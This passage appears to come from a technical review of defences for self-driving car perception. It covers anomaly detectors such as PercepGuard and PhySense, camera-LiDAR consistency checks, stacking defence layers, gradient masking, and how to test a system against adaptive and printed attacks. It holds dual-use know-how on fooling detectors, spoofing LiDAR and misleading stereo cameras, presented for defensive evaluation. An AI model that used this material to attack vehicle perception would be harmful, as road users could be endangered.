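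False alarms are a more immediate obstacle. PercepGuard wrongly flagged 5% of objects in BDD100K and 8% in the simulator. BDD100K's tracking videos contain about 130,000 objects in roughly 18 hours of footage, so PercepGuard would raise about 365 false alarms an hour, or six a minute, if the 5% rate applied to all of them. A car could not brake for each one, although it could ignore alarms about objects far from its path.

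Later tests by other teams also produced weaker results. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023), which proposes a competing defence, built 147 attacked sequences and reported an F1 score of 0.781 for PercepGuard. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1. A detection rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 5% would give an F1 score of about 0.97 with equal numbers of attacked and clean objects.

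Man and colleagues ran road tests with a 40-inch screen mounted on the back of a truck, and in other runs projected images onto the truck. PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks. It missed two when both vehicles were moving at 2 mph, a plausible speed for a pedestrian. It detected every adaptive attack, but those used the small patch that had rarely succeeded in simulation. Man and colleagues estimate that a screen for the largest patch would cost about $40,000. That cost is a weak deterrent if a cheap printed pattern works as well, which they did not test.

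PercepGuard can only check objects that the detector has found. An attack that hides a pedestrian leaves no track to examine.

### Reasoning from size, texture and behaviour

An attacker who changes an object's label may not be able to change all its physical properties. Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PhySense*, use this to detect false labels and suggest the correct ones. PhySense estimates each object's three-dimensional box from the camera image and then examines four kinds of evidence:

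- **Size.** How common are these dimensions among cars, pedestrians or bicycles?
- **Texture.** Do small patches of the surface look like metal or cloth?
- **Behaviour.** Does the object turn, stop and accelerate like a vehicle or a person?
- **Interactions.** Do nearby road users respond to it as they would to a vehicle or a person? A driver behind a mislabelled car, for example, still matches its speed and keeps a safe distance.

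PhySense uses a *conditional random field*, a statistical model that labels related objects jointly, to combine this evidence. It also carries labels forward from earlier frames when those labels have stayed consistent.

PhySense detected at least 99.6% of misclassifications on two real driving datasets, nuScenes and KITTI, and one simulated set. Its false-alarm rate was about 5% on nuScenes and in simulation, and zero on KITTI. Many errors were confusions between cars and trucks, which a planner may treat similarly. PhySense took 37 milliseconds per input on average, fast enough for 20 frames a second on the test computer.

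In the same study, PercepGuard detected 95.9% of attacks but had a false-alarm rate of 23.3%. Yu and colleagues attribute the false alarms to PercepGuard's training, which biased it towards labelling objects as vehicles. They also found that some attacked tracks had missing frames because the attacks did not work in every frame. A cyclist could then seem to jump between positions, and PercepGuard treated the jump as vehicle speed. Using several kinds of evidence reduces the damage from such errors. Removing size from PhySense lowered the share of labels it corrected from 98.3% to 70.2%, while removing any other kind of evidence lowered it to between 83.3% and 88.6%.

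The team also drove a Tesla Model 3 for 8.6 hours in places including car parks, residential streets and main roads, and tested printed, displayed and projected patterns on other vehicles. Accuracy was slightly lower than on the datasets because passing road users sometimes blocked the view. PhySense can use earlier frames to make up for short interruptions, but long ones remain a problem.

Adaptive attacks had limited success. Of the examples designed to disrupt the texture and behaviour analysis, 12.0% got past PhySense at least once. Attacks on its final output succeeded for 7.0% of examples, and attempts to exploit its memory of earlier frames never succeeded. Parts of PhySense don't provide gradients, so the attacker had to search by trial and error, which raises the same doubts about these results as about those for the complex input filters. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker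 with enough time and computing power could do better. None of the attacks specifically targeted the size estimate, even though it contributes most to the corrections and comes from the camera image, which the attacker can alter.

A related defence, VOGUES, checks an object's label against its estimated parts. *VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) reports that adaptive attacks needed perturbations 30 times stronger than those in earlier work on object tracking.

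### When working sensors disagree

Sensors often disagree even when there is no attack. A camera mounted behind the windscreen and a LiDAR on the roof have different blind spots and ranges, and darkness affects cameras far more than LiDAR. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), a study of false LiDAR objects created with mirrors, warns that at night the camera could miss a real obstacle and a simple check could then discard the correct LiDAR detection as false.

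A better check considers how likely the other sensor was to detect the object if it were real. Suppose a camera misses 2% of real pedestrians at 20 metres in daylight, and 70% at 80 metres in the dark. If the LiDAR reports a pedestrian who isn't there, the camera will almost always find nothing. At 20 metres in daylight, a missing camera detection is therefore about 50 times as likely for a false pedestrian as for a real one, which is strong evidence of a false object. At 80 metres in the dark, a missing detection is only about 1.4 times as likely, so the check should give it little weight.

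Attackers can also exploit a check that removes objects. Hallyburton and colleagues simulated extra LiDAR points behind a real car, which made CARLO treat the car as if laser pulses could pass through it. At 50 metres, CARLO deleted the car in more than 40% of attempts. A check should therefore leave the object in place and warn the planner, as Man and colleagues recommend for PercepGuard.

*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) points out that only a camera can read traffic signs, identify lane markings and see the colour of a traffic light. Other kinds of sensor cannot check these readings, so the study compares two models that use the same image, one that draws boxes around objects and one that outlines their shapes. A patch that fools only one model produces a mismatch, but both receive the altered pixels, so an adaptive attacker can try to fool them together.

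Movement and maps can provide some independent evidence about signs. When Man and colleagues displayed stop signs on the back of a moving truck, PercepGuard flagged every case where the detector accepted the sign, because stop signs don't normally travel along the road. A map of permanent signs could reveal that one has disappeared, but it wouldn't help with a temporary sign at roadworks.

### What a third sensor or a record over time adds

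Radar can settle a disagreement between a camera and a LiDAR if it can measure the quantity they disagree on. It measures distance directly, so it can expose a frustum attack that makes a real car appear further away. It is less useful against a false car placed behind a real one, because the real car may block its view. A thermal camera can help with false objects created by mirrors, since it would show only the background temperature where the LiDAR detects a solid object.

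A third sensor doesn't guarantee a correct majority, because if two sensors fail in the same way, a majority vote rejects the one that is right. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of attacks on LiDAR, describes an object that affects all three common sensors. Its smooth metal surface deflects radar, its coloured patch affects the camera and its reflective properties interfere with LiDAR.

A car could check its sensors against data from nearby cars, which view the scene from different positions. Duke University's *WARNING*, an article about the frustum attack, suggests sharing data this way because one attacker is unlikely to deceive all the cars at once. The 2022 thesis on sensor validation similarly proposes comparing point clouds from connected vehicles. Such a system would also need protection against false messages from other cars.

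A car can compare each sensor reading with a prediction based on earlier ones. A real car can't suddenly appear 10 metres ahead in an empty lane. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) compares the objects a LiDAR detector reports with those expected from their motion. The method detected spoofed cars with a success rate of 98% and a recall of 91%, at 41 frames a second. The study left attacks that span consecutive frames to future work.

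These checks are weakest against gradual attacks. Suppose a tracker accepts errors of up to half a metre between frames and receives five frames a second. An attacker who moves a false position by half a metre every frame creates an apparent speed of 2.5 metres a second without exceeding the limit. Radar can help because it measures speed towards or away from the car without comparing positions between frames.

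Relations between objects can also reveal a false distance. *Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception* (2025) builds one *scene graph*, a network of objects and their spatial relations, from the camera and another from the LiDAR. In its examples, an attacker moved a pedestrian or a van further away while keeping it in line with the camera image. The object's relations to other objects then differed between the two graphs, even though the boxes still matched. This is a promising defense against the frustum attack, but the paper supports it with case studies, which don't show how often the method would raise false alarms in traffic.

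### Choosing a response

The response should depend on what the sensors disagree about. The table gives reasonable defaults for a car already in motion.

| Disagreement | Initial response |
|---|---|
| One sensor detects an obstacle ahead and the other doesn't | Slow gently and keep the obstacle in the plan |
| Both detect it, but the distances differ | Plan for the nearer distance and don't accelerate |
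| Both detect it, but the labels differ | Allow for both kinds of movement |
| One sensor disagrees with several others across the scene | Reduce reliance on that sensor and lower the speed limit |

Slowing down is the easiest response to justify, because it gives the sensors more time and reduces the harm if the obstacle is real. But it also lets an attacker disrupt traffic. A graded response limits both risks. The car slows gently at the first mismatch and brakes harder only if the disagreement persists or a collision would soon become unavoidable. By slowing immediately, the car also loses less than the 9 metres it would lose by waiting.

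Relying on one sensor works only if the remaining data are sufficient for the decision. Kurniawan and colleagues propose measuring this before deployment. They train a model that can work with missing inputs, remove each group of sensors in turn and record how much probability the model assigns to a wrong class. They tested this on data from wearable sensors, using a model that recognises 12 physical activities. Most activities remained easy to distinguish, but without the ankle sensor, the model assigned an average probability of 0.91 to climbing stairs when the person was walking. A car designer could use the same test to find which decisions the car can't make safely without its cameras, then add a sensor or restrict how the car drives after a camera alarm.

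An infrared camera is one possible backup, and is among the defences under development in GuardAI, an EU-funded project on AI in safety-critical devices (Pikoulis, Mavrokefalidis and Lalos, 2026, *D2.2*). Infrared may work in the dark, but like LiDAR, it is poorly suited to reading signs or traffic lights.

Handing control to a person takes longer than either of the other responses. If a driver needs five seconds to understand the situation, a car at 30 metres a second travels 150 metres in that time. The car therefore has to keep itself safe during the handover, and a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel has to be able to stop safely on its own.

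## Combining the layers

No defence described so far stops every attack. The table below compares them in the order a developer builds them. Training is the first tier; filters, certified models and fusion are the second; and cross-sensor checks are the third. "Covers" means a test, a proof or the physics of the sensors gives good reason to expect the defence to stop most attacks of a given type within its stated limits. "Partly" means it stops some of them. "Misses" means it failed to stop them in tests or has no means of doing so.

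| Attack | Training | Input filter | Certified camera model | Camera-LiDAR fusion | Camera-LiDAR check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch on a person or vehicle | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Covers |
| One small sticker on a traffic sign | Partly | Partly | Covers | Misses | Misses |
| Adversarial clothing | Partly | Misses | Misses | Partly | Covers |
| Object with an altered shape | Partly | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |
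| False LiDAR points that ignore the camera | Misses | Misses | Misses | Covers | Covers |
| False LiDAR points in line with a real car | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Partly |

(The table leaves out projected light and films on the lens, because researchers have tested too few defences against them.)

Every column has at least one miss. Camera defences don't stop false LiDAR points, and LiDAR can't confirm what is printed on a sign. The total number of layers in a car therefore matters less than the number that apply to a given attack. A car with all five defences has three layers against a sticker on a sign, but only one partial layer against an object with an altered shape.

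The two right-hand columns rest more on reasoning than on tests. In the survey by Zhang, Luo and colleagues, researchers had tested only 4 of 59 attacks on detection or localisation against a system with sensor fusion. The survey also lists hardening the sensor itself, a defence outside the three tiers. Some newer LiDARs vary the timing of their pulses or give them a recognisable fingerprint so that the sensor can reject false returns. This could strengthen the last two rows, although researchers have already attacked these LiDARs.

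### When misses multiply

Suppose a car has three layers that each miss 20% of attacks. If the layers fail independently, the share of attacks that gets past all three is the product of their miss rates:

$$0.2 \times 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.008$$

Only 0.8% of attacks succeed. Now suppose that one attack in ten defeats all three layers, perhaps because they all depend on the same camera. Each layer still misses 20% of attacks overall, so it must miss about 11.1% of the remaining nine-tenths. The share that gets past all three is then

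$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.111^3 \approx 0.101$$

or about 10.1%, more than 12 times as high. A fourth layer with the same weakness would barely help, because the total can't fall below 10%.

Testing each layer separately won't reveal the difference, since each layer misses 20% of attacks in both cases. The developer has to run the same attacks against every layer and count how many get past all of them.

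Separately built neural networks tend to make mistakes on the same inputs. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help...?*, trained networks to classify small images of characters and objects. Even when the networks differed in training data, architecture and starting weights, the correlation between their errors was close to 0.60. If two layers each miss a share $p$ of attacks and their misses have correlation $\rho$, both miss

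$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

If two layers each fail with probability $p = 0.2$ and their failures have correlation $\rho = 0.6$, both fail 13.6% of the time, compared with 4% for independent layers. The experiment measured ordinary mistakes, so the correlation under attack could be higher or lower.

Gottschalk and colleagues also gave the networks different views of three-dimensional digits, as a stand-in for different sensors. This reduced the correlation between the networks' errors more than changing the networks did, but the errors were still not independent. Special training could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks less accurate.

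Software engineers have encountered the same problem. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers each wrote a program for the same task without communicating. Twenty-four of the programs failed on some inputs, and they failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

One reason is that some attacks are harder to catch than others. Suppose each layer misses 10% of easy attacks and 30% of hard ones, and half of all attacks are hard. Each layer then misses 20% overall. Even if the layers miss attacks independently within each group, all three miss $0.5 \times 0.1^3 + 0.5 \times 0.3^3 = 1.4\%$ of attacks. This is still far below the 20% that a single layer misses, but nearly twice the 0.8% predicted by multiplying the overall miss rates.

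### False alarms add up

If a car responds whenever any layer raises an alarm, each new layer adds its own false alarms. Three independent layers that each raise a false alarm on 1% of clean frames do so together on

$$1 - 0.99^3 = 2.97\%$$

of them. At 10 frames a second, that is about 1,070 frames an hour. Overlap between the layers is helpful here. If all three raised false alarms on exactly the same frames, the total would stay at 1%.

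Requiring several layers to agree reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. The next table uses the same three layers, each with a 20% miss rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, and assumes they fail independently.

| The car responds when | Attacks missed | False alarms on clean frames |
|---|---|---|
| Any layer raises an alarm | 0.8% | 2.97% |
| Two of the three do | 10.4% | 0.03% |
| All three do | 48.8% | 0.0001% |

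The strictest rule catches fewer attacks than one layer alone. The two-out-of-three rule cuts false alarms about a hundredfold and misses half as many attacks as a single layer.

Some layers, such as adversarial training and most input filters, never raise an alarm. They change the model or the image instead, which lowers accuracy on clean images. These losses can also accumulate, so a developer should measure them with all the layers running.

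### One attack that passes every layer

The calculations so far treat attacks as a fixed collection. An attacker who knows the layers can design a new attack for that particular combination. If layer $j$ raises an alarm when its score $D_j(x)$ is above zero, the attacker needs an input $x$ that fools the main model and also satisfies

$$\max_j D_j(x) \le 0$$

The three layers then act as one layer with a stricter test. An attacker who finds an input that passes this test gets past all three, even though they miss few older attacks.

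In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested whether combining several weak defences makes a strong one. They attacked three combinations with small digital changes to images of handwritten digits and everyday objects.

The first, *feature squeezing*, gives a classifier the original image and two simplified copies, one with fewer colours and one smoothed. It raises an alarm if the predictions differ too much. Its developers had reported 99.74% accuracy in separating attacked from clean images when the attacker did not know about the defence. The adaptive attack evaded it on every image tested. For digits, the attack needed changes only 23% larger than those needed to defeat colour reduction alone.

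The second defense combined a general classifier with specialists, each trained on a subset of the classes. The attack made all the relevant classifiers agree on the same wrong answer for every test image. The changes this required were 81% larger than those needed to fool a single classifier, but they were still small.

The third combined three detectors that other teams had designed separately, and raised an alarm if any of them did. On an undefended network, the attack needed an average change of 0.11, measured as the straight-line distance between the pixel values of the original and altered images. With all three detectors running, it needed 0.18, which was still too little for a person to notice.

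To find out why the detectors added so little, He and colleagues designed attacks against one detector at a time and tried them on the other two. One detector examined the image, another examined the network's internal activity, and the third compared the network's final features with those of normal images. The table gives the percentage of attacks that fooled each detector.

| Attack designed against | Image detector | Activity detector | Feature detector |
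|---|---|---|---|
| Image detector | 100 | 43 | 96 |
| Activity detector | 51 | 100 | 92 |
| Feature detector | 21 | 18 | 100 |

Attacks that beat either the image detector or the activity detector nearly always beat the feature detector too, so adding the feature detector gave almost no extra protection. Attacks that beat the image or activity detector were less likely to beat the other of the two. Even so, a search aimed at all three detectors found attacks that passed them all.

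The study is a limited guide to physical attacks. It measured how much the attacker had to change the image, whereas a sticker can be conspicuous and still work. But a sticker also has to survive printing and changes of viewpoint, so each extra layer might hinder its designer more than it hindered the attacker in the study. The three detectors were also known to be weak individually. The results show that combining weak defences does not always produce a strong one, but they do not establish whether better-matched layers could.

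### A filter and a trained detector that work together

Two layers work well together if an attack designed to get past one is easier for the other to stop. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (2024) calls two defences *aligned* when the first makes the second more effective, and *in conflict* when, for example, the second undoes changes made by the first.

Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD), the wavelet filter described earlier, is a good example of alignment. The filter blurs areas of strong contrast at up to three scales. Zhang, Chang and colleagues paired it with an adversarially trained detector, which resists patterns too faint for the filter to blur. The detector runs on the original image and on three filtered versions.

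The table gives AP50 for Faster R-CNN under adaptive attack. AdvPatch is a square patch, AdvTshirt is a larger patch on a shirt, and the other two are clothing patterns.

| Defence | AdvPatch | AdvTshirt | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.0 | 8.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Filter | 58.8 | 60.2 | 15.9 | 4.7 |
| Adversarial training | 55.5 | 9.6 | 29.1 | 39.6 |
| Both | 88.0 | 62.0 | 70.1 | 54.6 |

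Against the square patch, the filter alone lost 39% of its clean score and training alone lost 42%. If the layers were independent, multiplying these losses would predict a combined loss of about 16%, but the combined system lost only 8%. The comparison is rough, because AP50 isn't a miss rate and the attacker redesigned the patch for each defence, but it suggests that each layer covers the other's weaknesses. Against the larger shirt patch, adding training to the filter barely helped.

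The strongest evidence of alignment comes from three kinds of adaptive attack with the square patch.

| Adaptive attack | Filter alone | Filter and training |
|---|---|---|
| Follows gradients through the whole system | 71.7 | 90.0 |
| Also tries to reduce the contrast the filter measures | 71.9 | 88.0 |
| Uses only low-contrast patterns | 58.8 | 92.7 |

Low-contrast patterns worked best against the filter alone but worst against the filter and trained detector together, because the trained detector resists them. Training also pushes the attacker toward higher-contrast patterns, which are easier for the filter to find. Patches designed against the trained detector had more contrast than ordinary parts of an image at all six scales measured.

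Adding a filter to a trained detector can also reduce the detector's accuracy. Putting JPEG compression in front of the same trained detector lowered AP50 against the square patch from 55.5 to 52.6 and the clean score from 96.0 to 89.9. ASD left the clean score on pedestrian photographs almost unchanged. On COCO, a more varied set of photographs, it lowered a stricter average precision from 0.374 to 0.349, so it does reduce accuracy somewhat in ordinary use.

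The physical test can't show whether the combination is better than training alone, because training alone already scored almost perfectly. The combination scored 100 on both clothing patterns, while the filter alone scored 85.9 on AdvTexture and 19.0 on AdvCaT. For this test, Zhang, Chang and colleagues replayed recorded videos of people wearing clothes designed to fool an undefended detector, not one protected by both layers.

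### Stripes that mislead stereo cameras

A stereo camera shows how layers that look different can share a weakness. It has two lenses a short distance apart. Software finds the same point in both images and measures its shift from one to the other, called the *disparity*. The distance to the point is

$$Z = \frac{fB}{d}$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $B$ the distance between the lenses and $d$ the disparity. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and lenses 12 centimetres apart, an object 10 metres away has a disparity of 12 pixels. If the software makes an error of four pixels, it places the object at 7.5 or 15 metres.

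Repeating stripes look alike, so stereo software can match a stripe in one image to the wrong stripe in the other. In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) used simple repeating patterns to control the apparent distance of real obstacles. They tested two standard matching algorithms, three deep-learning models, two commercial stereo cameras and a model that fuses stereo images with LiDAR, and found the weakness across these designs. With one of the cameras, the ZED2, they could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres further away or 12 metres closer.

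The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a road test in which researchers projected a chequerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. Half a second of projection was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used driving system. In simulation, the attack worked at speeds up to 40 km/h.

The same stripes can mislead both a matching algorithm and a neural network if both have to find matching points in the same pair of images, so running them side by side doesn't provide two independent layers. Adding LiDAR data to the network didn't remove the weakness. A separate LiDAR detector would be a better second layer because it doesn't match images. An error of 12 metres would be obvious if the system compared the LiDAR distance with the image-based distance before fusing them.

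Such a check would also raise some alarms without an attack. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, notes that the same errors can happen naturally, for example because of fences and other regularly spaced objects. A car that drives past many railings would raise frequent alarms unless it could recognise these cases.

Repeating patterns don't always fool stereo cameras. *DepthVanish* (2025) tested a plain repeated patch on an object 7 metres away, and the estimated distance was 7.1 metres. Bhupathiraju and colleagues trace the weakness partly to how stereo cameras sample pixels and how they are calibrated, which may help explain why results differ. Developers should test the cameras and software that the vehicle will actually use.

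Existing defences failed against the attack, so the team targeted the weakness it exploits. Their method uses the similarity scores from the matching step to detect when several matches fit almost equally well, and suppresses the resulting depth errors. They also changed how the deep-learning models respond to repeating patterns. When several layers share a weakness, fixing it can be more useful than adding another layer that has it too.

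### Choosing layers within a budget

The best second layer is the one that stops the most attacks the first layer misses. Suppose layer A misses 20 of 100 test attacks. Layer B misses 15, including 12 that A also misses. Layer C misses 40, including only four that A also misses. C is much weaker than B on its own, but A and C together miss four attacks, while A and B together miss 12. The developer then has to repeat the test with attacks designed against the chosen pair.

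Adversarial training is a sensible first layer if a suitable backbone is available, because it adds no delay on the road and raises no alarms. For obstacles, the next layer is usually a camera-LiDAR check, particularly if the car already runs a separate detector for each sensor. For traffic signs, a certified classifier is a better second layer, since it only processes a small cropped image. The fastest version of PatchCURE takes about 5 milliseconds per image on the graphics card its developers used. A car without LiDAR has to depend more on filters and on checking whether objects move as their labels would suggest.

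Whether the layers meet the time limit depends on how they connect. An input filter has to finish before the detector starts, so their times add up. A LiDAR detector can run at the same time as the camera's detector, so the delay is that of the slower one, provided the car has enough computing power for both.

Returns can diminish quickly, as with the wavelet filter. The times are for one Nvidia RTX 3080 card and include running the trained detector. The AP50 scores are for the square patch.

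| Version | Time per image | AP50 under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Trained detector only | 22.5 ms | 55.5 |
| With the filter, one detection pass | 23.3 ms | 78.9 |
| With the filter, four detection passes | 56.8 ms | 88.0 |

The first 0.8 milliseconds add 23 points, and the next 33.5 add only nine. The full version is too slow for 20 frames a second on this card unless the computer can process the four images in parallel. A single pass with two scales instead of three scored 81.5, so tuning the faster version recovers part of the difference.

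The combined system also needs a limit on false alarms. If a car may brake needlessly once in ten hours, then at 10 frames a second it is allowed one false alarm in 360,000 frames. If any of three layers can trigger the brakes, each can raise a false alarm on only about one frame in a million. A layer with a 1% false-alarm rate is about 10,000 times over that limit and shouldn't control the brakes on its own, but it could still prompt a gentler response or start a second check.

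Running a slow check only on frames that a fast check flags saves a lot of computing. If the fast check flags 1% of clean frames, PatchCleanser, which takes 672 milliseconds per image, adds an average of less than 7 milliseconds per clean frame. The result for a flagged frame still arrives two-thirds of a second late, so the car would have to slow down in the meantime.

This arrangement also misses more attacks, because the second check, which takes more compute, never examines a frame that the first has passed. If each check catches 80% of attacks independently, the two in sequence catch 64%, compared with 96% if either could raise the alarm alone. An attacker could also trigger the first check repeatedly to keep the second one busy. The designer should therefore limit how many frames can wait for the second check, and have the car slow down when the queue reaches that limit.

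## Testing the defended system

A developer can test a defended vision system in five stages. Each stage takes more work than the one before and drops an assumption that the earlier results relied on. Every stage should test the complete system, with all its filters, checks and fallbacks running, because layers that work when tested separately can still fail when combined.

| Test | A pass shows that | A pass leaves open |
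|---|---|---|
| Clean inputs | the defence preserves ordinary performance | whether it stops any attack |
| Known attacks | it stops attacks whose designers did not know about it | what an attacker who knows the defence can do |
| Adaptive attacks on the whole pipeline | the testers' best search failed | whether a better search would succeed |
| Printed or built objects | the result holds for real cameras and light | other conditions, and the effect on driving |
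| Closed-loop driving | the vehicle acted safely in the tested scenarios | other speeds, roads and objects |

(In a *closed-loop* test, the system's output controls a real or simulated vehicle, so each decision changes what the sensors record next.)

A claim of robustness is false if any attack within the threat model succeeds, and it remains unproven however many attacks fail. It therefore makes sense to start with the tests that need the fewest resources and fix any failure before running the more demanding ones.

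### Clean inputs and known attacks

The clean test measures missed objects, false alarms and delay. Rare false alarms take a long time to measure. If false alarms occur independently, a system exactly at the earlier limit of one needless braking in ten hours has a chance of $e^{-T/10}$ of raising none in $T$ hours, which falls to 5% at 30 hours. A developer therefore needs about 30 hours of driving without a false alarm to be reasonably confident that the system meets the limit. Recorded drives are enough, provided they include the low sun, spray and railings that tend to cause false alarms.

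Testers should count misses separately for each range of distances. YOLO v2 found no clean stop signs beyond 20 metres, which leaves no margin at 35 mph, because a car at that speed needs about 20 metres to stop even when braking hard.

For known attacks, a public collection such as the APDE benchmark is a quick way to find gross failures and to check that a software update hasn't weakened the defence. The method of scoring matters when there are several attacks. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, recommend using the best attack for each image:

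$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\min_{a\in A}\;c\big(a(x_i)\big)$$

Here $A$ is the set of attacks, $a(x_i)$ is image $i$ after attack $a$, and $c$ is 1 if the system's answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on 50 of 100 images, and a second attack fools it on the other 50. Accuracy is 50% under either attack alone, but 0% if the attacker can choose between them for each image. With printed patches, the attacker chooses once per scene rather than once per frame, since nobody can swap the print while the car approaches.

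### Gradient masking and its warning signs

Some input filters may have resisted adaptive attacks because of gradient masking, which hides a weakness from the usual search for adversarial examples without removing it. A filter that masks gradients can score very well in testing and still fail against a better search.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference in 2018. All nine were claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model, and none came with a proof. Seven relied on gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of those seven completely and one partially, while staying within the limits on the attacker stated in each defence's paper.

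They found three causes. Some defences include a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding pixel values. A tester can run the real step when computing the output and substitute a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Other defences behave randomly, so a gradient from one run is unreliable, but averaging gradients over many runs gives a usable direction. The remaining defences pass the image through such a long chain of calculations that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows without limit. The tester can often rewrite the search to avoid the chain.

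One of the random defences resized and padded each image by random amounts. Its developers called an attack over many random choices "computationally impossible", and their own strongest attack left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues ran an attack over many random choices and reduced accuracy to zero.

Five results suggest that a defence is masking its gradients:

- An attack that takes one step does better than one that takes many. The longer search should never be worse, so it has probably got stuck.
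- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack, even though the white-box attacker knows more.
- An attack with no limit on its changes fails on some images. For a camera model, the physical equivalent is a patch that covers the whole sign.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient search missed.
- Allowing larger changes doesn't make the attack more successful.

Athalye and colleagues had warned that their list of signs might be incomplete, but researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) tested a defence that adds random noise inside the network and whose developers had observed none of the five signs. Under attack, an adversarially trained network had an accuracy of 50.9% without the noise and an apparent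 60.6% with it. When the attack averaged its gradients over 25 runs, accuracy with the noise fell to 44.5%, so the noise had made the network weaker. They recommend adding this averaging to the checks, but caution that some masking may still go undetected.

### Designing an adaptive attack

A defence may survive an adaptive attack only because the attack was poor. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked 13 defences from leading machine-learning conferences. The developers of nearly all of them had already tried adaptive attacks. Using only well-known techniques, Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy of every defence below what its developers had reported, in most cases to about the level of an undefended model. The developers had often made the mistake of reusing an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting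 it to the new one.

The 13 defences were chosen to illustrate different ideas, so the result isn't a failure rate for defences in general. The study is most useful for its account of how to build a proper test, which can be summarised as seven rules.

1. Start with a plain gradient search and add complexity only when it fails. It is easier to see why a simple attack failed.
2. Attack the whole defence, including every step that processes the image before it reaches the model.
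3. Look for the parts that matter. A complicated defence often depends on one or two components, and an attack on those may be enough.
4. Choose a goal that is easy to search for. To get past a module that detects attacks, for instance, it can help to imitate the internal features of a normal image from another class.
5. Make sure the goal really measures success. A search that lowers the average confidence of a detector's boxes can score well and still leave one confident box around the pedestrian.
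6. Try several search methods, including some that need no gradient, and give each enough steps and restarts.
7. If the defence includes adversarial training, train it against a strong attack. Otherwise the model learns to resist only weak ones.

A report on a defence that combines adversarial training with another method should include the score for adversarial training alone. Athalye and colleagues tested a defence that encoded pixel values in discrete steps and trained the model on attacks against that encoding. Its developers had reported 80% accuracy under attack. A better attack reduced this to 30%, while adversarial training without the encoding kept about 50%.

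Tramèr and colleagues stress that no single attack would have beaten all 13 defences, so a standard set of attacks from a software library can't replace designing an attack for the specific defence. A buyer should ask who designed the attack, how long they spent on it and what they tried that failed. Preferably, the testers should not be the people who built the defence.

Both studies concerned small digital changes to images, but a vehicle gives the tester more to attack. If the vehicle has a cross-sensor check, the attack has to fool the detector without triggering the check, for as many frames as the tracker requires. If the threat model includes attacks on the LiDAR, the tester should change the camera and LiDAR data together.

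Attacking a certified defence is still a useful check on the software. If an attack within the stated limits pushes accuracy below the certified level, the code or the proof contains an error. Attacks just outside the limits show how quickly protection disappears.

### Printed objects and reconstructed scenes

A physical test checks whether the earlier results hold when a real camera records a real object. Khan and colleagues found in their review that such tests are scarce. The testers should design the object to attack the complete defended system.

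Small numbers of trials are a common weakness. If an attack fails in all of $n$ independent trials, its true success rate could still be as high as

$$1-0.05^{1/n}$$

at 95% confidence. That is 63% after three trials, 26% after ten and 1% after 300. Frames from one video are not independent, so a thousand frames from a single approach may be worth little more than one trial.

Varying distance, angle and light by hand takes days. AdvScene, a method by Yuan and Zhang, does most of this on a computer. It builds a computer model of a real scene from photographs, attaches a fixed patch to the surface of an object in the model and renders the scene from new viewpoints, about 2,450 per scene in the main experiments.

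To check the method, Yuan and Zhang stuck printed patches to seven objects (including road signs and a laptop) and took about 300 photographs of each scene. They compared the photographs with AdvScene's images from the same camera positions, and with images made by the usual shortcut of warping a flat picture of the patch and pasting it on. The table gives the percentage of images in which the attack worked.

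| Distance and viewing angle | Real photographs | AdvScene | Pasted patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m, 45° or more | 0.2 | 0.0 | 59.9 |
| 1 to 3 m, under 15° | 60.7 | 63.7 | 44.5 |
| Over 3 m, under 15° | 24.7 | 42.2 | 13.9 |
| Over 3 m, 15° to 45° | 20.2 | 34.8 | 8.3 |
| All images | 45.3 | 46.0 | 51.7 |

Testing with the pasted patch suggests a serious threat at close, steep angles, where the real patch almost never worked. Beyond 3 metres, it understates the threat. Many of the defence scores in earlier sections come from pasted patches, so they may be too high or too low at particular viewpoints.

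AdvScene's overall figure is almost exactly right, partly by luck. Beyond 3 metres it overstates the attack by about 15 to 17 points, and a car makes nearly all its decisions at those distances. The comparison also used an image classifier, whereas the main experiments used detectors in the driving scenes. For a vehicle, AdvScene is therefore most useful for finding dangerous viewpoints, which the developer can then check with a printed patch.

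In the driving scenes, the strength of an attack depended on which way the camera moved, because a car passes a roadside sign on one side only. YOLOv8 and RT-DETR were vulnerable from different viewpoints, so comparing the two detectors from a single position could favour the wrong one. Yuan and Zhang subtracted the failure rate on clean images from the failure rate with the patch, so that difficult views didn't count as successful attacks. Their experiments used undefended models, so a developer would have to run the defended system on the rendered images and redesign the patches for that system.

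### From a misread frame to a driving error

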